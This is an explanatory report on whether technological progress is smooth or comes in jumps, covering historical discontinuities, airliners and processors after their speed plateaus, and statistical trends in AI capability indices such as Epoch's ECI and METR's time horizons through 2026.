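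The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since Sempere counted whole technologies and relied on judgement, while AI Impacts counted individual measures and used data. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big discontinuity, and confirmed only three. At that rate, a similar investigation would confirm about 5 of Sempere's 12. Large jumps therefore seem to occur in perhaps one technology in ten, though this estimate rests on a handful of cases and one person's judgement.

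### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts' survey is more informative about the circumstances in which jumps happen than about how often they happen. Grace separated measures of an activity's main purpose from measures of incidental product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's firing rate. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. The Paris Gun's designers gave up accuracy and destructive power to fire shells 25 miles high, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

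This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother where many people are competing to improve something valuable. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, because explosive power jumped even though armies cared a great deal about it. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion building the bomb, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Yudkowsky's case for a jump in AI depends on AI being a similar exception.

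Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, made 19 years of progress at once in 1956. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour a year, and it rose by 129 miles an hour a year over the next nine years. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress, whereas the punctuated model predicts a plateau. The pyramids followed the punctuated pattern more closely. Egyptian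 builders broke the height record five times in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The survey includes only two trends from AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, which Baciak and colleagues use to mark the start of an era, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image-recognition errors. However, that trend consisted of two years of contest results, so it is weak evidence for or against a jump.

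### Staircases in commercial products

A ten-year standard misses most of what happens in a fast-moving industry. M'Hamdi and Jeong worked at a finer scale, using 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Their main results come from 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they took the level that only the top 1% of a year's products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. (Where lower values are better, they used the bottom 1%.) They counted a year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%, and treated consecutive advance years as a single episode.

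Of the 63 episodes that M'Hamdi and Jeong found, 49 (77.8%) lasted one observed year. They also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first gain accounted for 79.3% of the window's total improvement.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. A component that improved by exactly 20% every year would never register an advance, while one that improved by exactly 30% would register a single unbroken episode. A component that averaged 20% with ordinary variation would cross the threshold only in its better years, so it would appear to advance in isolated bursts. When M'Hamdi and Jeong tried other thresholds between 0.05 (a gain of 12%) and 0.30 (a doubling), the share of single-year episodes stayed between 72.4% and 82.8%. At 0.40, only 18 episodes remained, and all lasted one year.

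A simple calculation suggests that chance alone could produce these numbers. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly readings (11%) were advances. If advances arrived at random, another would follow the next year 11% of the time, so about 89% of episodes would last a single year. The observed 77.8% is lower, although it comes from the smaller, hand-picked sample. Chance could also produce the 79.3% figure, because every window starts with a year selected for its large gain. Suppose a typical advance adds 0.20 on the logarithmic scale and an average year adds 0.03. Then the first year would account for 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03 + 0.03), or 77% of the window's gain, even if the years came in random order.

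Yearly data add further distortions. Six small improvements within one year look the same as a single leap. Where a year has too few products to count, the next reading includes the missing year's gain as well. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that a real test would compare their records with models of smooth progress and of rare random events. They also did not measure how much of a component's total improvement came from its few largest advances, which is the central issue in the punctuated model. Their results show that individual specifications improve unevenly from year to year, but not that long plateaus separate the improvements.

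Those plateaus are clearer in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), in which the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets. They found irregular steps separated by periods of little improvement, rather than the single S-curve that the standard theory predicted. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested whether this pattern could improve forecasts. Their "Step And Wait" model predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes, and assumes no change in between. They fitted it and several rival models to data on 25 technologies, leaving out the last five years, and compared the forecasts for those years with what had happened.

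| Forecasting method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |
| Three kinds of S-curve | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |

A forecast of no improvement beat every smooth curve, so flat stretches lasting years must have been common. But part of the flatness comes from the method. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale and assumed that nothing improved between announcements, which they list as a limitation.

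The waits between improvements also varied widely, averaging almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and only 15 months for magnetic storage. Magnetic storage improved by about 40% at each step, so monthly measurements would show separate jumps, while measurements every five years would show steady growth. In markets with more rival technologies, the steps were smaller, as Christiano would expect, but the waits between them were longer.

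AI Impacts' survey counts only gains ahead of trend, so it picks up few regular steps like these. The steps also tend to disappear when a measure combines many technologies. Sood and colleagues estimate that the speed of fibre-optic links rose about ninefold at a time, with nearly two years between steps. But when AI Impacts measured the performance of all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015, as bandwidth multiplied by distance, it found no jump of even ten years' progress. Single products can therefore improve in steps while broad measures grow smoothly, much as in the theories of overlapping advances.

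### Airliners after speed levelled off

Airliner speeds levelled off mainly because flying faster was not worth the price. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 to 950 kilometres an hour, and a Boeing 787 now cruises at about 900. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines ever operated it regularly. Air resistance climbs steeply near the speed of sound, and *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025) notes that, other things being equal, an aircraft designed to fly faster burns more fuel for each tonne it carries.

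Other measures of air travel kept improving, especially safety. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) found that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, instruments, training, air traffic control and accident investigation made flying about 39 times safer, with no gain in speed.

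Fuel use also fell, but less evenly, with the gains coming in bursts. Hameed and Rutherford modelled the fuel that new jets burn to carry a tonne one kilometre, and found that it dropped 43% between 1970 and 2024. Boeing's *Fuel efficiency through the jet age* gives a larger reduction of 80% per journey since the 1960s, but it starts earlier and uses a different measure.

| Period | New aircraft types | Yearly change in fuel per tonne-kilometre |
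|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 14 | −3.4% |
| 1985–1989 | 21 | −2.1% |
| 1990–1994 | 21 | −1.3% |
| 1995–1999 | 32 | −0.2% |
| 2000–2004 | 24 | +0.2% |
| 2005–2009 | 26 | −1.5% |
| 2010–2014 | 23 | −0.5% |
| 2015–2019 | 17 | −3.5% |
| 2020–2024 | 4 | +0.4% |

Hameed and Rutherford blame the latest stall on a shortage of new designs. Manufacturers introduced only four new types after 2020, and 99% of deliveries were of older types. A shortage explains the stall around 2000 less well, because new types were plentiful then. Airlines were buying many small regional jets, which burn more fuel per tonne carried. Efficiency kept improving by 0.7% to 1.1% a year on a second measure that is less sensitive to the mix of aircraft.

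Airlines and manufacturers can save only a limited amount of fuel with an existing aircraft design. A package of engine improvements saves 2% or 3%, while a new generation of aircraft has typically saved about 15%. Airlines can also fill more seats. According to IATA's *2024 aviation emissions efficiency gains vs. rising totals*, emissions per tonne of passengers and cargo carried fell by 3.7% in 2024, mainly because aircraft were unusually full. Emissions per tonne of capacity, whether used or not, fell by only 1.6%, because new aircraft were arriving late. In Hameed and Rutherford's model, passengers already occupy 82% or 83% of the seats on a typical flight, so filling the rest would save at most about a sixth of the fuel per passenger, and airlines could make that gain only once.

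Airliners are therefore only a partial example of better engineering making up for a plateau. Their speed stopped increasing, but manufacturers kept designing new wings and engines and using lighter materials, and when new designs stopped coming, fuel efficiency stalled too. These improvements also did not replace speed. A traveller who needs to get from London to New York in under four hours cannot buy such a flight today, however safe or economical airliners have become.

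### Processors after clock speed levelled off

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes each second. Intel's leading desktop chip ran at 25 million cycles a second in 1989 and 3.8 billion in late 2004, about 150 times as fast after 15 years. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 billion in short bursts, less than twice as fast as in 2004.

Heat limited how fast a chip's clock could run. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, which allowed a faster clock. By about 2005, lowering the voltage further made transistors leak too much current, so a faster clock would overheat the chip. Transistors kept shrinking, though, and designers used the extra ones to put several processing cores on each chip, add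 instructions that handle many numbers at once and build chips specialised for one kind of work.

Software had to change to make use of them. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this could matter by running seven versions of a program on the same 18-core computer. Each version multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

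| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the previous version | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 |
| Work shared among the cores | 69.8 | 7.8 | 366 |
| Tables split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 |
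| Hand-chosen instructions for this processor | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 |

A job that had taken seven hours now took less than half a second on the same hardware. The largest gain came from rearranging the work so the processor spent less time waiting for data. Together with the changes of programming language, this made the program nearly 900 times faster. Spreading the work over many cores and using the processor's special instructions made it about 70 times faster again.

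The gains were so large because the first version used less than a thousandth of 1% of the computer's theoretical peak speed. Few people who cared about speed would have written it that way, since tuned software for multiplying tables of numbers already existed. The final version reached about 40% of the peak, so perfect programming could make it at most 2.5 times faster. The improvement was a very large level shift, and repeating it would require new hardware or a different method of calculation.

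Many programs can be sped up much less. If 5% of a task has to happen in strict sequence, extra cores can make the whole task at most 20 times faster. Specialised chips can do better on work that suits them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi and colleagues, 2017) reported that Google's first chip for running neural networks ran them 15 to 30 times as fast as general-purpose and graphics processors of the same period, despite a clock speed of only 700 million cycles a second. The chip was useless for most other jobs. Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software, algorithms and specialised hardware to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the regular gains that came from smaller transistors. If they are right, a plateau in one basic measure could make overall progress more jumpy.

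### How far the comparison carries to AI

Engineering could substitute for speed in both cases because passengers wanted a cheap, safe journey and computer users wanted finished calculations, and speed was only a means to these. This substitution wasn't possible for incandescent bulbs, because their buyers wanted more light for the same electricity, which was the measure that had stalled. Sood and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of these bulbs rose by only 1% or 2% a year, compared with about 9% to 13% for the light-emitting diodes that replaced them. Airliners and processors are well-known examples partly because the substitution worked, so they are as biased a sample as AI Impacts' list of suspected jumps.

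Much of the demand for AI resembles the demand for air travel. A company that uses a model to check invoices wants correct invoices at a low price, and doesn't mind whether they come from a more capable model or a better harness. The matrix example suggests the gains from better engineering could be very large if people are using models as wastefully as the Python program used its computer. But those gains would have a ceiling, and nobody knows a language model's ceiling as exactly as a processor's theoretical peak.

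The analogy is weakest for tasks that a model cannot do at all. A slower cruising speed only delays an aircraft's arrival, but range determines whether it can make the trip, as the 1919 flight showed. An aircraft that can fly only 1,000 miles cannot cross the Atlantic, however safe and economical it becomes, unless it can refuel halfway. Breaking a task into steps that an existing model can manage is like refuelling, and it works only if the task can be divided that way.

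Both industries also kept improving their core technology while the headline measure stayed flat. Aircraft got new engines and processors got more transistors. The closest parallel is an AI industry in which scores stop rising but chips get cheaper and developers keep training new models that are smaller, faster or more specialised. If developers stopped training new models and improved only the harnesses, the better parallel would be an airline trying to save fuel with the aircraft it already owns.

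## Trend lines fitted to AI benchmarks

AI capability has no natural unit, like the knots in which AI Impacts could compare ships and aircraft, so drawing a trend line requires building a scale first. Two of the most widely cited scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. On both, progress appears to have sped up around 2024. Each uses a statistical model to turn many test results into one number per AI system, and some features of the resulting trends come from the statistical model itself.

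### One scale from many benchmarks

No single benchmark could compare models over several years, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given most models of 2023 a score near zero. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

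p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, one with a difficulty of 120 and the other with a difficulty of 160.

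| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 1% |
| 130 | 73% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

When ability rises from 130 to 150, scores on both the easy and the hard benchmark rise by 22 percentage points. When ability rises by the same amount again, to 170, the easy benchmark shows a gain of only 4 points, which looks like a plateau, while the hard one shows a gain of 46, which looks like a breakthrough. A plateau or jump on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that progress in ability has slowed or sped up.

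The index can compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. An old model might share some benchmarks with a newer one, which shares others with the latest model, though errors build up along the chain. The predictions depend only on the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

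### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measured tasks by how long they take human experts, a unit that people already understand. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this time strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a task. The suggested reason is that AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing each one.

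Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR turns this into a measurement. The 2026 version has 228 software tasks, each with an automatic scorer. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks repeatedly without help, and METR fits the curve

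ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is t = 2^(α/β).

For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less. The calculation does not include the time that the AI itself takes.

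A model with a 50% horizon of two hours tends to do some two-hour tasks reliably and fail others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian compared each AI system's attempts at the same task, and found that in 83% of cases the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, METR's curve would have implied about 60%. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an even chance of success.

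### One bend or a jump

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the 17 record scores among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024 and the rate of improvement nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which is the increase Baciak and colleagues cite. Epoch AI then resampled the data many times, and in 90% of the estimates the faster rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the slower one. METR's time horizons showed a similar change, with a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

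That comparison tested only one alternative, a single straight line, so it could not distinguish a sudden change from smooth acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test with eight candidate curves, in which y is the score and t is the time in years.

| Candidate | Formula | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two independent lines | Possible jump and change of slope |
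| Line with at most one break | Break chosen by a statistical criterion | Possible change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Continuing acceleration |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rate rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at a finite date |

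Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Because the time horizons were on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to them meant exponential growth in task length.

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged the candidates on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

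On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. That might explain the lack of acceleration, but the data also cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

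The result is more useful as a description of what happened than as a forecasting method. In mid-2024, nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first one came out that September. Reasoning is also only one possible cause, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and began spending more computation on each answer over the same few months.

### Before and after the first reasoning models

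Epoch AI has since repeated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The difference from the earlier figure of 15 does not show a slowdown, because the new analysis groups models by type instead of by date and leaves out models from before 2023.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and an early version of o1, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, so AI Impacts would count it as a discontinuity of less than a year. The change in slope has mattered more. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, which would widen the gap by another 16 points over the next two years.

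The jump also helps explain why the first estimate was so early. A method that requires its trend lines to meet has to represent a jump as an earlier bend. The two newer lines, if extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. The 90% interval for the April bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ended before the event that Epoch AI now considers the likely cause.

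A trend line can hide plateaus, so it helps to look at the record itself at regular intervals.

| Date | Best ECI score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| 15 September 2023 | 126.2 | 0.0 |
| 15 March 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 September 2024 | 136.6 | 10.1 |
| 15 March 2025 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| 15 September 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| 15 March 2026 | 158.6 | 8.6 |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 3.9 |

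The first four rows appear to fit the punctuated model, with a year-long standstill and then a burst, but the standstill depends on one uncertain score. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record in March 2023 with 126.2, but the 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scored 121.9. If the March version was no better than the June one, the record rose by more than 4 points over the year. The evidence for the burst is stronger, although 3.5 of its 10.1 points came from ordinary models in the spring of 2024 and the rest from o1-mini.

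The later rows fit the punctuated model badly because no plateau followed the burst. The record kept rising by 6 to 9 points every half-year until March 2026. Seventeen releases raised it between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The two largest steps, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 12.7 of the 36.3 points gained, or 35%. Progress was uneven, but most of it came from the other fifteen releases, none of which added more than 3.2 points.

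The smaller gain in the last row covers five and a half months and ends with twelve weeks without a new record. Two earlier gaps between records, in the winter of 2024–25, were slightly longer. The index includes few unreleased models, so it may lag behind the best existing systems. If the reasoning line continues, a model that sets a new record at the start of 2027 should score about 170 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 166 to 176). A record well below that would be some evidence that the faster trend is fading.

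### METR's doubling times

METR has published successively shorter doubling times, but they cover different periods and different sets of tasks.

| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
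| November 2026 | Recent trend | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The long-run doubling time did not change, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Little of this drop reflected new progress. The different mix of tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which made the line between them steeper. METR also re-estimated fewer models than before. It thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

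The testing software also matters. On identical tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old software and 78 minutes with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were within the margins of error, but were as large as several months of progress at the long-run rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of publicly available models in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives the doubling time of 3.6 months. That is about half the original seven months, but longer than January's estimate for the period since 2024, which rested on few models.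 The estimated pace has therefore not increased with every update.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

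### Uncertain horizons, sturdier rates

Estimates of the longest time horizons are very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. Engineers had also timed only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates.

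The rate of growth is less sensitive to such errors. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 4.5 months. The two ends of the interval give doubling times of 5.3 and 3.4 months. This range is much narrower than the twelvefold range in the horizon because so many doublings separate the two models.

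In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this more thoroughly by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

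An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to faster engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

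METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

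On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, both versions of the new method beat the standard one on all twelve scoring measures, mostly because of better estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Frontier systems passed through the 2-to-15-minute range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so the exact horizons are least reliable for those years, which include the period just before the apparent break.

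Still, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their method also estimates each system's ability directly, as the ECI does, and those estimates nearly match METR's published horizons after a simple rescaling. They suggest that METR's chart may have been showing ability on these tasks all along, with labels in minutes and hours that fit better in some places than in others. The trend keeps its shape under this reading, but a statement such as "this model can do 15-minute tasks" is weaker than it sounds.

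They also see no reason why the relationship should hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data they analysed. Difficulty might level off again, so that horizons could leap from a week to a month with little new ability, or it might rise so steeply that a model that kept improving would appear to stall. METR itself found little connection between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming problems, likewise treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, dependent on the choice of human baseline and the type of task.

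### Which findings survive

The ECI doesn't rely on estimates of how long tasks take humans, but its precision also depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by resampling the data and refitting the index, and each refit assumes the same logistic curve. Scores also shift as the data change. GPT-5.2 was 2 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the first analysis but is slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little, although the 36-point rise since GPT-4 is far too large to come from such revisions.

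The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on many of the same models and the ECI includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. Epoch AI notes that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is good evidence that progress on checkable work sped up, but little independent evidence about other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research tasks.

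Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Without one, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall may reflect the choice of measure more than the change in capability. For example, if each ECI point above 137 represented less than half as much improvement as each point below, the steeper line for reasoning models would disappear. The logistic formula makes the points equal in terms of predicted scores, but it cannot show that they are equal in scientific or economic value.

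The objection is weaker against findings that depend only on which model is better. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, the best model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning group, ten weeks later. The 90% interval for o1 (140.9 to 143.7) lies entirely above the one for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4). Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot reverse that order, so reasoning models had a real advantage on these benchmarks. The change of slope is less certain because it depends on the scale having equal units. But it appears both on a scale of predicted scores and on a scale of human working time, so a critic would have to explain why both are distorted in the same direction.

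METR's November results give only one measurement of work that depends on judgment, and a low score at one date is compatible with any rate of improvement. *TasteVal* measured such judgment across successive models and suggests that it is improving. It is still unclear whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level.

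## Evidence from inside AI companies in 2026

Public benchmark results mostly cover released models, so a change of pace can take months to show up in them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some internal measurements, including a few for models that outsiders could not use. Anthropic's index has risen faster since late 2025, while Google DeepMind reported no change of pace. OpenAI's measure has accelerated the most, but it tracks capability only loosely.

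### The Mythos Preview gain

Anthropic scores its models on AECI, a version of the ECI that adds results from the company's private benchmarks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model scored about 161 on Anthropic's chart, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months, so the discontinuity size by AI Impacts' method is about four months.

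Anthropic tested for acceleration by fitting one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it, and the result depended heavily on which model it chose. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times.

A single jump can produce this pattern. Suppose a trend rises 15 points a year and one model scores 6 points above it. A second line that branches from the trend five months before that model must rise about 29 points a year to reach the new score, and one that branches two months before must rise 51. The closer the break is to the jump, the larger the apparent acceleration. Only Mythos Preview came after the later of Anthropic's two breaks, and no method can distinguish a level shift from a slope change with one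 data point.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the line through the models up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and set no record, so its score does not show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or how fast Anthropic's best systems would improve next.

### A larger model, a research advance or a favourable test

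Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats this as evidence that the model was about five times as large. A company that makes one unusually large model gets some future progress early. It cannot increase model size this much every few months, so progress should then slow to its usual rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that training Mythos Preview had taken about 10²⁷ operations.

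That guess now looks doubtful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. If Mythos Preview was similar, scale explains less of its gain than outsiders assumed.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that it came from human research, without significant help from AI. The company would not describe the advance publicly, and acknowledged that its most direct evidence was also the hardest to substantiate.

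The third possibility is that AECI overstated the model's gain. A company that uses private benchmarks to guide its work can improve on them more than elsewhere. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI, Mythos Preview fell on the industry's existing trend. The conversion started from Anthropic's own numbers, so it does not independently confirm or refute the gain, but it suggests that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was catching up. The summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, and that few models and tests linked the internal data to the public data.

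### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published more data in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

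The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and learned the date each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) counts these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment, because they put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. But the team did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

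METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis raised this problem of unequal units about all such indices, and here the choice of assumption determines whether growth accelerated substantially or barely at all.

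Based on everything they saw, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

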